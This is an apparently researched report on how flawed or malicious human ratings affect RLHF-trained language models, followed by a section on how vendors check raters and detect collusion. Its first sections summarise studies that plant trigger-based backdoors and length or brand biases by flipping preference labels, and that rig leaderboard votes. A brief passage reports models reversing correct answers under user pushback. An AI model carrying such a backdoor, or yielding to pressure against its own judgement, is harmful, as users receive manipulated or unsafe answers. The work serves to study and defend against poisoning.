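*RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiment closest to raters sharing a shortcut. The researchers trained LLaMA-7B, an early Meta model, on a public set of safety comparisons after flipping 5% of the labels to favor the longer answer. Its answers grew from an average of 63 tokens (words or fragments of words) to 86, and 73% of them were longer than those of a model trained on the original labels. Its safety changed less. The share of answers that an automatic checker classed as harmful rose from 7.4% to 9.9%, and the reward model scored the safer of two answers higher 69% of the time instead of 70%.

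The researchers used a method they call RankPoison, which chooses the pairs to flip by examining the whole dataset. Their comparison method is more relevant to raters. They again flipped 5% of the labels, but picked the pairs at random from those in which the shorter answer had won. Average length rose to 74 tokens, and the share of harmful answers rose to 13.7%. They call this method "Random Flip", but every flip favoured the longer answer, so it simulates a coordinated error rather than random carelessness.

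Raters who always pick the longer answer would need to supply about 10% of the ratings to get 5% of the labels wrong, if the shorter answer is better in about half of all pairs. On this evidence, a tenth of the raters doing this to save time, with no intent to sabotage the model, could make its answers about a sixth longer and nearly double the share of harmful ones. The evidence comes from one small model, however, so this conclusion is tentative.

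Wang and colleagues produced an even larger change in tone. When they flipped 5% of the labels to favour answers with more exclamation marks, the frequency of exclamation marks in the model's responses rose from 1.7% to 76%. Many of Project Lily's rules concern similar small habits.

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, tested the attack that Casper and colleagues had worried about, in which a malicious rater plants a backdoor. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a secret trigger. They used Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons and Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and corrupted 0.5% of the data, or 212 conversations. The smaller reward model's accuracy at picking the safer answer fell from 73% to 42.5% when the trigger was present. Its accuracy without the trigger didn't fall, so an ordinary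 test would have missed the backdoor.

Getting the backdoor into the policy was much harder and took about 5% of the data, or roughly 2,100 conversations, for both sizes of model. A backdoor limited to one harmful topic worked at 3%, but had little effect on other topics. The policy's answers to ordinary prompts remained about as safe as before. Rando and Tramèr suspect that RLHF tolerates small amounts of poisoning for the same reason that it tolerates raters who often disagree. The dataset offered little other protection, because the person who wrote each prompt was also the only one who judged the two replies.

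Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes one of these steps because it has no reward model. In *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) tested poisoning attacks on DPO with 7-billion-parameter models from Meta, Mistral and Google, using the same Anthropic data. With a trigger and randomly chosen pairs, they needed to corrupt 4–5% of the data, about as much as in ordinary RLHF. When they chose the pairs that would influence the model most, corrupting 0.5% had a similar effect. On a harm scale of one to five, GPT-4 rated a Llama 2 model's triggered answers 3.42 with 0.5% of the data corrupted this way, and 3.43 with 4% corrupted at random. On a second measure, based on a clean reward model, the selected pairs were somewhat less effective than the random ones.

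The results without a trigger are more relevant to ordinary rating work. Making the model generally harmful required corrupting 25% of the data with selected pairs, or 50% with random ones. Under the flip formula, a 50% random error rate leaves no preference in any pair, so the random attack had to erase almost all of the safety signal. Pathmanathan and colleagues call 25% impractical.

### Why some models resist and others don't

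The same corrupted data can affect some models far more than others. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) used DPO to train 22 models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. One test altered 3% of Anthropic's comparisons so that the preferred answer mentioned a target, such as Tesla or Starbucks, whenever a trigger was present. The trigger raised the average rate of such mentions by 82 percentage points in Alibaba's Qwen-1.5-14b, but by less than one point in 01.AI's Yi-1.5-9b. Most models behaved almost normally without the trigger.

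In a second test, the researchers reversed 5% of the preferences in UltraFeedback, a public dataset with separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. They tied the reversals to the same trigger and added no new content. On an automatic scorer, triggered answers lost 21 to 58 points for helpfulness, depending on the model, but never more than 12 for honesty.

Larger models weren't reliably safer, since vulnerability to the inserted content tended to rise with size in Qwen-2.5 models and fall with size in Yi-1.5 models. Fu and colleagues also conclude that even a small amount of corrupted data can change behaviour dramatically, but their fitted curves only partly support this. Each extra percentage point of altered data multiplied Llama-3-8b's rate of Tesla mentions by about four. This curve is nearly flat at first, so altering the first half a percent of the data has very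 little effect.

One of their tests resembles a guideline change. Each prompt stated the current year, and the researchers corrupted only the ratings for prompts dated 2024 or 2025, which made up 3% of the data. Llama-3-8b's helpfulness score stayed near 63 when the prompt gave a year from 2020 to 2023 and fell to about 27 for 2024 and 2025. It was also low for 2026 and 2027, at 28 and 32, although the training data contained neither year. The model had learned something like "from 2024 onwards". Developers often include the date in a chatbot's hidden instructions. If the training prompts also include those dates, a policy might learn a change in raters' standards in the same way. However, the researchers did not test a real guideline change, and real prompts rarely line up so neatly with a change in the ratings.

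A model can learn a corrupted preference without fully acting on it. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested this with DPO, using any prompt about AI as the trigger. With 10% of the comparisons corrupted, Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B learned to prefer the answers hostile to AI in the training pairs, but the hostility carried over only partly to the answers they wrote for new prompts. Rando and Tramèr saw a similar gap between their reward models and their policies.

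### Votes from users and votes on a leaderboard

Developers also use feedback from unpaid raters, such as users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated a malicious user who could only write prompts and vote on the replies. They trained Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on 2,000 votes, 10% of them from this user. When asked to choose between two statements, the model picked a false claim about an invented animal 65% of the time, up from 5%. It picked false financial news 81% of the time, up from 34%. Its score on a short test of general knowledge hardly changed.

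The model rarely stated these falsehoods unprompted. In open-ended answers, they had no clear effect even when 40% of 5,000 votes were malicious, though they appeared in 16% of answers in a preliminary run with 10,000 votes, half of them malicious. Insecure computer code, by contrast, appeared in 60% of open-ended solutions with the original 200 malicious votes. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do than to make it accept a new fact. The main results also depend on KTO, a training method that uses single up or down votes. With DPO, the paper reports only 11% for multiple choice and 5% for open-ended answers, yet calls the effects comparable.

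The number of malicious votes seemed to matter more than their share. When the researchers added 10,000 ordinary votes to 100 malicious ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time. Concentration can explain why this differs from the flip arithmetic, in which only the share counts. The malicious votes were 1% of the data but probably almost all of the votes on that question, and ordinary votes on other topics, such as recipes or homework, don't correct a false claim about the stock market.

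Leaderboards use votes to rank models rather than train them. On Chatbot Arena, visitors compare answers from two anonymous models, and the site turns their votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry formula. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) simulated manipulation offline, using 1.7 million past votes on 129 models. Adding 20,000 dishonest votes raised a chosen model by about four places when only votes in that model's own comparisons were used to promote it, and by about ten when votes in all comparisons were used.

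Votes between two other models can raise the chosen model's rank because the formula links all the scores. If a model that has often beaten the chosen one starts losing to weaker models, its score falls and the chosen model may overtake it. Honest votes offered little protection, since adding 100,000 of them reduced the manipulator's gain by about one place on average. Min and colleagues found that a few hundred votes could improve a model's rank. They also cite a 2025 paper by Huang and colleagues, in which the less efficient approach took more than 10,000 votes to raise a low-ranked model one place and more than 20,000 to do the same for a high-ranked one.

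These simulations assume that the voter can usually tell which anonymous model wrote which answer. A more realistic test used 25 models, about 23,000 past votes and a program that guessed the models' identities. In that test, the two best strategies gained about five and three places on average.

Paid rating differs from both kinds of voting. A user chooses the subject and may be the only person to vote on it, while a vendor usually decides what a rater sees and can give the same task to someone else. Companies have a commercial reason to manipulate a leaderboard, but a paid rater gains nothing if a model mentions Starbucks. A leaderboard gives each model one score based on thousands of votes, while a reward model has to score answers that nobody has rated, so a few odd ratings can affect answers to many similar prompts or have no effect.

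### Would real raters do this much damage?

Most of the attacks depend on abilities that raters lack. Wang and colleagues could search the entire dataset, and Pathmanathan and colleagues first trained a clean model to find out which pairs were most influential. That knowledge doesn't transfer well between models, because the most influential pairs for Llama 2 hardly overlapped with those for the other two models. A rater on Project Lily has no way of knowing which tasks will influence the model most.

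Raters also can't usually add a trigger. Anthropic's early raters wrote their own prompts, so a backdoor was conceivable, but Project Lily's raters judge conversations that users have already had. Without a trigger, the shares needed for general harm were very large. A group could still link its choices to something that already occurs in prompts, as Wang and colleagues did by flipping labels only for questions containing "How". Their model gave longer answers than the clean model to 70% of those questions and to 54% of the others.

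Most raters want to get paid, and sabotage takes effort that earns them nothing. Their answers become coordinated through things like a shared shortcut or chatbot, which have more in common with "Random Flip" than with a backdoor. These are less precise than a backdoor but can involve many more people. On a project with 1,000 equally active accounts, corrupting 5% of the data would take 50 accounts that gave only wrong ratings, and organising them in secret would be difficult. A shortcut that saves time could spread to 100 accounts without any organisation.

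Rando and Tramèr acknowledge that the experiments also left out the checks a vendor would normally apply. Good checks would raise the number of bad ratings a group needs to submit. But a rater who picks the longer answer only on close calls might pass them, and a small group has the most influence on close calls.

None of these studies trained a model comparable to the leading ones of 2026. The results on the effect of model size are mixed, so today's models may not be immune, and the same percentages may not apply to them. The experiments are evidence that a few percent of ratings can change a model's behaviour when those ratings all favour the same change.

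### Training methods that tolerate bad ratings

If a developer knew that raters made random mistakes at rate e, they could invert the flip formula and recover the true preference from an observed share q as (q − e)/(1 − 2e). For example, with 20% random flips, an observed 53% corresponds to the original 55%.

The same correction makes coordinated error worse. If a group of 20% always votes for B, the observed share for A on the close pair is 44%. Correcting the bad votes as if they were random flips lowers this to 40%, even further from the true 55%. The correction is designed for errors that are equally likely in either direction, so it treats the group's votes as evidence of a stronger preference for B.

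Fu and colleagues tested rDPO, a version of DPO designed for noisy labels, on Llama-2-7b. The attack lowered the targeted quality by an average of 28.6 points, compared with 30.0 for ordinary DPO. rDPO was more vulnerable only on helpfulness, by about half a point, though the paper describes it as more vulnerable overall. Another variant, IPO, reduced the average loss to 22.7 points. However, its answers without the trigger differed more from a clean model's, by about 12 points instead of 6.5, so some of the apparent protection may have come from doing worse on ordinary prompts.

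Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, treat bad labels as rare outliers, without assuming that the mistakes are random. Their method, R³M, in effect adds a correction to any comparison that the reward model can't otherwise fit, and penalizes corrections so that most stay at zero. In experiments on robot control and text generation, it made the reward model more robust to several types of corrupted label.

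Its guarantee requires the number of bad labels to grow more slowly than the dataset. An increase from 100 bad labels in 10,000 to 1,000 in a million would meet this requirement, because the share falls from 1% to 0.1%. A group that supplies 5% of every weekly batch would violate it, however much data the developer collects. The group's choices must also look unusual. If the group supplies 30% of the ratings on a topic and always picks B, while 60% of careful raters prefer A, only 42% of the recorded choices favour A, and the careful ratings start to look like the outliers.

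Deleting suspicious ratings has the same weakness. Wang and colleagues removed the 5% of comparisons that their reward model found hardest to fit and trained again. The share of answers that were longer than the clean model's fell only from 73% to 65%, while the share of harmful answers rose from 9.9% to 12%, presumably because the filter had removed some unusual but correct safety judgements. On the simulated leaderboard, Min and colleagues discarded votes that contradicted the models' past results, but the manipulator still gained at least six places with either of the two best strategies.

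A developer can also limit a group's influence before training by assigning tasks to raters at random across topics. A group that supplies 3% of all ratings then supplies about 3% in each topic, and can reverse only preferences on which the other raters are almost evenly split. Random assignment is easy for questions of tone, which any trained rater can judge, but much harder for medicine or law, where the developer may have only a few dozen qualified raters, who may all know one another.

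## How individual raters are checked

Random assignment limits how much damage a bad rater can do, but the developer still has to find that rater. Vendors run a series of checks, starting before a new rater's first paid task. These checks are good at catching raters who guess or don't read, but bad at catching those who make consistent mistakes or the same mistakes as many other raters.

### Screening tests and gold questions

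*HREF* (2024), a benchmark of how well models follow instructions, recruited raters on Prolific who had a degree and an approval rating above 99%. Applicants then had to compare ten pairs of answers that were easy to tell apart and get at least nine right. A test like this is cheap and removes people who can't do the task or don't try. But applicants know it is a test and may be less careful afterwards. If an account has been traded, the person doing the work may not be the one who passed the test.

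A test also selects only for what it measures. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors who did well on a test of sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups and skill at spotting harmful outputs. A separate group from the same vendors took no test. The screened raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time and the unscreened raters 77.3%. The test may still have worked, since it wasn't meant to select for agreement.

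Gold questions are mixed in with normal tasks, so they show how carefully raters usually work better than an entrance test does. How well they expose guessing depends on the number of questions and the pass mark. A rater who guesses on ten questions with two options each will get eight or more right 5.5% of the time, because 56 of the 1,024 equally likely patterns of right and wrong answers contain at least eight right answers.

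Raising the pass mark to nine cuts the guesser's chance of passing to 1.1%, but it also fails more good raters. Someone who gets 90% of such questions right passes 93% of the time with a mark of eight, but only 74% with nine. A longer test can fail more guessers and pass more good raters. With 20 questions and a mark of 16, the guesser passes 0.6% of the time and the good rater 96%.

A longer test doesn't catch a rater who has the answers. The developer can only replace the questions, which helps until the new ones leak.

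Raters who use shortcuts can also pass. If the longer answer is right in 80% of the gold questions, a rater who always picks it has a 68% chance of getting at least eight out of ten right. If the developer balances the set so that the longer answer is right only half of the time, always picking it works no better than guessing. Balancing the set takes little more than some care in choosing the questions.

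The main expense of gold questions, whose correct answers are already known, is paying raters for work that produces no new data. If one task in 20 is a gold question, a rater has to complete 200 tasks to produce ten results, and a rater who stops reading the tasks may get through most of those 200 before anyone notices. The developer also has to recheck the gold answers after every guideline change, or the test will fail raters who follow the new guidelines.

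### Asking the same question twice

Repeated items need no answer key, so a developer can use them for questions of taste. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, recommend repeating 5–8% of each rater's tasks, with at least 20 other tasks in between so that the rater doesn't simply remember the first answer. In their example, five raters judge 2,000 items each at $0.50 an item, and repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 budget.

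Showing raters the same comparison twice exposes those who answer at random. It also exposes those who always pick the answer on the left, if the developer swaps the positions the second time. It doesn't catch raters who always pick the longer answer, or who have misread the guideline and apply the misreading every time, because their choices are consistent.

Ghafouri and colleagues call for at least 15 to 20 repeated pairs per rater, which is enough to find only the worst cases. Suppose a careful rater is right 75% of the time on hard pairs and makes mistakes independently each time. This rater would give the same answer twice on 62.5% of pairs, or about 12 or 13 out of 20. Someone guessing at random would give the same answer twice on 12 or more of the 20 pairs about a quarter of the time.

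Most public datasets contain few repeats, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for people who had rated similar prompts differently. They used two datasets with 100-point scales. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' replies. In the other, from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people scored the same 150 prompts from benign to maximally harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to measure how similar the prompts were, and counted a rater's scores on two similar prompts as inconsistent if they were at least 15 points apart.

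In PluriHarms, 36% of the 673 pairs of scores were inconsistent, but this is less serious than it sounds because the scores came from only seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers considered one prompt more harmful than the other in four of them. On the three pairs they considered equivalent, 16.7% of the raters' scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. On the other four pairs, the more harmful prompt scored more than 15 points lower in 7.9% of cases.

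The rate of inconsistent pairs in PRISM is unclear. The paper's main table gives 136 out of 683, or 20%, while an appendix gives 55% of a much larger set at the same similarity threshold. In 44 cases, a rater scored exactly the same reply to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. The researchers judged that in 25 of these the rater probably had no real preference. One rater gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

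In another 14 cases, the rater seemed to have made up a preference on the spot. For example, one person gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model a score of 87 and later 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Four cases looked like confusion or inattention, and one looked like a real but unsettled opinion. The researchers selected these cases because they were inconsistent, so the proportions don't show how common each problem is among ordinary ratings.

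### Removing inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues then tested whether removing inconsistent raters would change which prompts count as harmful, using a different measure of consistency. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated how much each rater's scores varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation in random sets of the same rater's scores. A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores vary about as much within a theme as across randomly chosen prompts.

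The half of raters with lower ratios gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average. If this measure captures carelessness, careless raters tend to be lenient, so their errors won't average out. The researchers also simulated a project that draws five raters per prompt and labels each prompt harmful or not by majority vote, with 50 points as the cutoff. They report that removing the inconsistent raters changed the majority label for 18.6% of prompts.

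That figure is hard to reconstruct. According to an appendix, the labels for 17 of the 150 prompts (11%) changed when the simulation drew only on the more consistent half of the raters, and another 11 changed when it drew only on the less consistent half. These add up to 28, or 18.7%, but the paper doesn't state that it calculated its total this way. The filter was also drastic, since it removed half of the raters and not just a few bad ones.

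A bigger problem is that the measure can treat careful raters as inconsistent. PluriHarms deliberately includes mild and severe prompts about similar subjects, so a careful rater's scores may vary widely within a theme. Someone who gives 10 to a cautious question about self-harm and 95 to a request for a method looks inconsistent, while someone who gives 90 to everything about self-harm looks consistent. The "consistent" half may therefore be stricter partly because it contains people who judge by topic, and removing the other half could discard some of the most careful raters.

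The study shows that the choice of raters can change safety labels and that a seemingly neutral quality filter can make them stricter. It doesn't show that the filtered labels are better, and Ghafouri and colleagues say it is an open question whether such filtering improves a reward model. They also found that raters' age, education, politics and other traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency, so a vendor couldn't avoid it by hiring people with different traits.

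### Comparing raters with each other

A vendor can also give several raters the same task and look for people who often disagree with the rest. Some agreement is luck, so researchers often correct for it with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures how much two raters agree beyond chance, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Suppose two raters agree on 80 of 100 pairs, and each chooses answer A 70% of the time. If they chose at random at that rate, both would pick A on 49% of pairs and both would pick B on 9%, so they would agree on 58%. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. With the same 80% agreement, kappa would be 0.60 if each rater chose A half of the time and −0.11 if each chose it 90% of the time.

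Low agreement with colleagues can reveal a rater who guesses or has misunderstood the task, but any error that the group shares raises kappa. Two raters who always pick the longer answer have a kappa of 1 with each other, while the one honest rater on their team, who agrees with them less often, appears unreliable. If the vendor ties pay to agreement, the honest rater has a financial reason to pick the longer answer too.

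Published figures for raw agreement are fairly modest. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI project, raters comparing summaries agreed with each other 72% of the time. Using the most common choice among three raters, rather than a single rater's choice, raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but excluding raters with low agreement didn't help. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) cites 63% agreement between researchers and raters for Anthropic's 2022 data. If each answer wins half of the time, 63% corresponds to a kappa of 0.26, and InstructGPT's 72.6% to 0.45.

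NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets have much higher agreement figures, but most were calculated after filtering. They use a weighted kappa, which squares the distance between two scores, so a gap of four points on a five-point scale counts 16 times as much as a gap of one. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) has separate scores for each answer. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) adds comparisons of the same answers, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) has more than 40,000 new comparisons from over 6,400 raters.

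| Data | Stage | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, helpfulness scores | First collection | 0.465 |
| | After clearer instructions and vendor checks | 0.706 |
| | After removing tasks with large disagreements | 0.791 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference, comparisons | Raw | 0.489 |
| | After removing outlying ratings and tasks with large disagreements | 0.843 |
| | After also removing ties | 0.878 |
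| HelpSteer3-Preference, comparisons | After filtering | 0.890 |

The filter for comparisons keeps the three ratings of each task that are closest together, out of as many as five, and drops the task if even those three are too far apart. This makes high agreement almost inevitable. If five people tossed coins to choose between two answers, at least three would always match, so keeping the closest three would produce perfect agreement from random choices. The filter also raises agreement on HelpSteer's six-point scale, though by less. The 0.890 therefore describes only the ratings that NVIDIA kept, and the 0.489 is the better guide to how well raters agree when they first see a task.

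Filtering may not explain all of the improvement. During HelpSteer2, the researchers and their vendor also clarified how the guideline applied to unclear cases, such as whether an answer's coherence depends on earlier turns of the conversation. This may have produced real agreement, but the paper doesn't separate its effect from that of removing raters and ratings. The process took a lot of work. An average of 3.41 raters judged each answer, at least two people reviewed every rating, and the project discarded about half of the ratings it collected.

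A vendor's raters can also share a style that comparing them with each other won't reveal. In HelpSteer3-Preference, raters managed by Scale AI often called one answer clearly better, while those managed by Translated, a second vendor, hedged more. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters to be decisive, but Translated's raters handled the multilingual prompts, which may have been easier.

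### When disagreement is honest

Low agreement is a bad sign only if the question has one right answer. In PluriHarms, raters disagreed more about prompts of middling to fairly high harm than about clearly benign ones. People who had experienced more online toxicity tended to give higher harm scores, while raters who were male, liberal or more educated tended to give lower ones. These traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in scores, or 6.9% when Li and colleagues included combinations of traits, so they predict any one person's ratings poorly. But because the differences were systematic, a vendor that drops raters for disagreeing with the majority may drop some groups more than others.

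Li and colleagues deliberately chose borderline prompts, so ordinary rating work should produce less disagreement than their study did. The HelpSteer2 team also recognised that some differences were a matter of taste and set its cut-off to tolerate gaps of up to two points. Even so, its filter for comparisons would probably discard the bakery pair if half the raters strongly preferred warmth and half strongly preferred bluntness. The remaining data would look cleaner, but the reward model would learn nothing from one of the cases where users most clearly want different things.

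### Estimating each rater's error rate

Majority voting gives a careless rater as much weight as a careful one. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates how reliable each rater is without an answer key. It works as follows:

1. Guess the right answer to each task, usually by taking the majority choice.
2. Compare each rater's choices with those answers to estimate how often the rater picks B when A is right, and A when B is right.
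3. Recalculate the probability of each answer, giving more weight to raters with low error rates.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimates stop changing.

Suppose the method estimates that Ana is wrong 10% of the time and that Ben and Carla are each wrong 40% of the time. On one task, Ana picks A and the other two pick B. If A is right, the chance of these three choices is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.144. If B is right, it is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.036. If both answers were equally likely to begin with, A is now four times as likely as B, so the method selects A even though most raters picked B.

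Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if raters err independently once the right answer is fixed. If Carla copied Ben, her choice adds no evidence, and the comparison should be 0.9 × 0.4 against 0.1 × 0.6, which makes A six times as likely. The error is small here because Ben and Carla have little weight, but it can ruin the result when copiers form a majority.

If three of five raters always pick the longer answer, it wins every majority vote, so the first step treats it as the right answer to every task. The second step therefore estimates that the three are always right. Suppose the other two raters judge honestly and are right 75% of the time, and the longer answer is really better 60% of the time. The honest raters then pick the longer answer on 55% of tasks, so the method rates them as little better than guessers. Repeating the steps reinforces these estimates. The final answers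 are right 60% of the time, compared with 75% for either honest rater alone.

Crowd-BT, published in 2013, applies a similar idea to comparisons. It gives each rater a reliability η (eta) and adds it to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(rater picks A over B) = η × sigmoid(r_A − r_B) + (1 − η) × sigmoid(r_B − r_A)

The method looks for the scores and reliabilities that make the recorded choices most likely. A rater with an η of 1 follows the ordinary formula, one with an η of 0.5 picks at random, and one with an η near 0 tends to pick the worse answer. In the earlier bakery example, the ordinary formula gave the warm answer a 69% chance of being picked. A rater with an η of 0.9 would pick it 65% of the time, and one with an η of 0.1 would pick it 35%. Crowd-BT can also learn from a consistent saboteur by reversing that person's choices.

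It also multiplies the probabilities of all the recorded choices, which treats the choices as independent given the scores and reliabilities. If most raters choose by length, the scores will track length too, and those raters will get high reliabilities. Reversing every score and replacing every η with 1 − η fits the data equally well, so the method needs a starting assumption to identify which raters are right, usually that most raters are right more often than wrong.

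Neither method allows for honest differences in taste, so a rater who prefers blunt answers looks unreliable on a team that prefers warm ones. Both methods also require raters to share tasks, which doesn't always happen in large projects. HelpSteer2 had about 1,000 raters, and Wang and colleagues note that the same people rarely received the same sets of tasks.

### Reviewers and signs of AI use

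A senior rater can notice mistakes that don't show up in the numbers, such as a sensible choice whose stated reason contradicts it. Review takes more work than the other checks because someone has to reread what the rater did. To make it easier, some projects ask raters to explain their choices. HelpSteer3-Preference asked for one or two sentences, let raters search the internet, and banned the use of language models.

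On OpenAI projects, reviewers also look for raters who break such a ban. Instructions that Cox obtained forbid reviewers to use AI detectors such as GPTZero because "They are not reliable." Reviewers also can't use AI, including Grammarly and AI translation, to assess work or write feedback. They must judge the overall pattern rather than rely on one clue. Possible signs include repeated words, punctuation typical of AI (such as too many em dashes), and unusually fast work.

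The rule about patterns is sensible, since many people like em dashes, but reviewers will still make mistakes. Suppose 100 of 1,000 raters use AI, and reviewers correctly suspect 80 of them. If they also suspect 10% of the 900 honest raters, they will wrongly suspect 90 people, more than the 80 cheats they find. The instructions also tell reviewers not to tell raters why they are under suspicion, because this would help raters hide their AI use, but it leaves an honest rater with little chance to explain.

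Speed is the easiest signal to collect, because the rating software can record it automatically. A rater who chooses between two 500-word answers in ten seconds hasn't read them. But a rater can open a task and wait before answering, and an expert may be quick for good reasons. Software can also block pasted text, as Wu did in his study, but this doesn't stop a rater from asking a chatbot on another device which answer is better and then typing a reason by hand. The signs in the OpenAI instructions wouldn't reliably reveal this unless the rater was also suspiciously fast.

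### Reasons for choices that raters never made

A reviewer may also learn less about a rater's choice from written reasons than they would expect. In Wu's March 2026 study, 50 people on Prolific each compared 20 pairs of answers from Anthropic's data. After some choices, a new page showed the selected answer and asked for a reason. Four times per person, the page secretly showed the other answer under the words "You selected this response as the better one."

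Participants did not point out the swap in 91% of the 200 cases, and 39 of the 50 participants never pointed it out. One participant had chosen an answer that linked the name "morning star" to the planet Venus, but when shown the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, praised it as specific and accurate. The reasons people gave for swapped answers resembled their genuine ones in length and writing time.

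Some participants probably noticed swaps but didn't mention them. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the written reason mentioned it, but 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps during or after the task. Rating software also doesn't normally swap people's choices, so the experiment doesn't show that 91% of real ratings are unreliable. It does show that a fluent reason is weak evidence that the rater had that reason when choosing, or even chose that answer. A reviewer who reads only the reasons could approve every rating, including the swapped ones.

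Replacing reviewers with language models may not help. Wu tested 15 models by telling each one that it had chosen the opposite of its actual answer. Nine almost always detected the error, but when a user openly disagreed with a model's real choice and asked it to reconsider, the typical model changed its answer about 91% of the time.

### Errors that accuracy scores hide

Developers can also check ratings indirectly, by testing how often the reward model prefers the same answer as the raters. Wu randomly reversed some of the labels in Anthropic's comparisons, then trained small reward models on them. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, a drop few developers would investigate.

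This is because accuracy records only which answer is preferred, and random errors at this rate don't change that. The score gap between better and worse answers shrank much faster. It halved when Wu reversed about 16% of the labels for a model with 86 million parameters, and about 33% for one with 2 billion.

To see whether the smaller gap matters in practice, Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, used the corrupted reward models to pick the best answer to each prompt, and scored the chosen answers with a reward model trained on the original labels. The more labels he had reversed, the less the selection improved the answers, and with 50% reversed it did no better than picking at random. Even that reward model gave its chosen answers higher scores when there were more to choose from, so a developer watching only those scores would have thought that selection was working.

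The effect also depended on which pairs were reversed. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. Gold questions cover the clear cases, where errors did less harm in this experiment.

Wu could detect even 10% corruption by training several reward models and comparing them with models trained on clean ratings, but a developer rarely has ratings it knows are clean. Wu also kept the original labels in the test set. In a real project, the same raters usually label the test data too, so a reward model that learns their shared errors will look more accurate.

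## How coordination and drift are detected

To find errors that raters share, a developer has to check which tasks each rater got wrong, as well as how many. Suppose two raters judge the same 100 tasks and make 20 mistakes each. If they work separately and their mistakes fall at random, about a fifth of one rater's mistakes should be on tasks the other also got wrong, which is four tasks. Fifteen shared mistakes would need an explanation, because chance would produce that many in fewer than one in a billion such pairs.

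An ordinary agreement score would make this pair look excellent. Two independent raters who are each right 80% of the time agree on about 68 tasks in 100 (64 that both get right and 4 that both get wrong). The pair with fifteen shared mistakes agree on 90. Two honest raters who are each right 95% of the time would agree about as often, so the high agreement is a warning only because neither of these raters is that accurate.

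Shared mistakes are stronger evidence of copying than shared right answers because independent raters rarely make the same mistake. Suppose two raters are each right on 80% of tasks. If they work independently, they are both right on 64% of tasks and both wrong on 4%. If one copies everything from the other, those figures rise to 80% and 20%. Each shared right answer therefore multiplies the odds of copying by 1.25, while each shared mistake multiplies them by five.

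### Comparing every pair of raters

A large workforce has so many pairs of raters that some will appear to be colluding by chance. A thousand raters form 499,500 pairs. If every pair shared 100 tasks and every rater made 20 mistakes, more than 300 innocent pairs would share ten or more mistakes. To keep the chance of any false alarm below 5%, the developer would have to ignore pairs with fewer than 14 shared mistakes, and would therefore miss some real colluders.

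*Investigating the existence of social networks in cheating behaviors in medical students* (Monteiro, Silva-Pereira and Severo, 2018) applied a test with this kind of correction to 7,403 exam papers from the University of Porto. The test compared the number of questions that two students both got right with the number their marks would predict, and it flagged 151 pairs. Seating plans were available for two of the courses with flagged pairs, and all seven pairs flagged in those courses had sat next to each other. The test did not use seating data, so this is good evidence that it found real copying, at least in those seven cases.

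Questions of taste have no correct answers, so collusion on them can't be detected by counting mistakes. *Detecting Non-Adversarial Collusion in Crowdsourcing* (KhudaBukhsh, Carbonell and Jansen, 2014) instead compares how raters depart from the average. In its data, 123 people scored 20 products from one to ten for an e-commerce company, and 36 later admitted colluding, in about six groups of two to eleven. The colluders' scores weren't identical, presumably because they had made small changes to avoid detection.

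The method subtracts each product's average score from every score it received, then compares two raters' deviations using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical patterns and near 0 for unrelated ones. A rater who scores three products 3 above, 2 below and 1 above the average has a similarity of 0.98 with one who scores them 2 above, 2 below and 1 above. KhudaBukhsh and colleagues flagged every pair above 0.85.

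The method classified 93.5% of the raters correctly. It caught 94.7% of the colluders, and 85.7% of the people it flagged had colluded. These percentages fit 38 colluders, not 36, if the method missed two and flagged six other people. KhudaBukhsh and colleagues suggest that some of the apparent false alarms may have been colluders who didn't confess.

Counting each detected group as a single rater with the group's average score reduced the effect of collusion. The median shift in a product's average score fell from 5.3% to 0.7%, and the largest shift fell from 17.9% to 2.9%.

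About 30% of the raters in this dataset colluded, which KhudaBukhsh and colleagues acknowledge is higher than usual. If only 20 of 1,000 raters colluded and the error rates stayed the same, the method would catch 19 of them and wrongly flag about 69 honest raters. More tasks per rater should help, since accuracy in their simulations reached 99% with 25 tasks or more. But a choice between two answers carries less information than a score out of ten, so a developer would probably need many more than 25 comparisons per rater.

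### Groups, linked accounts and leaked answers

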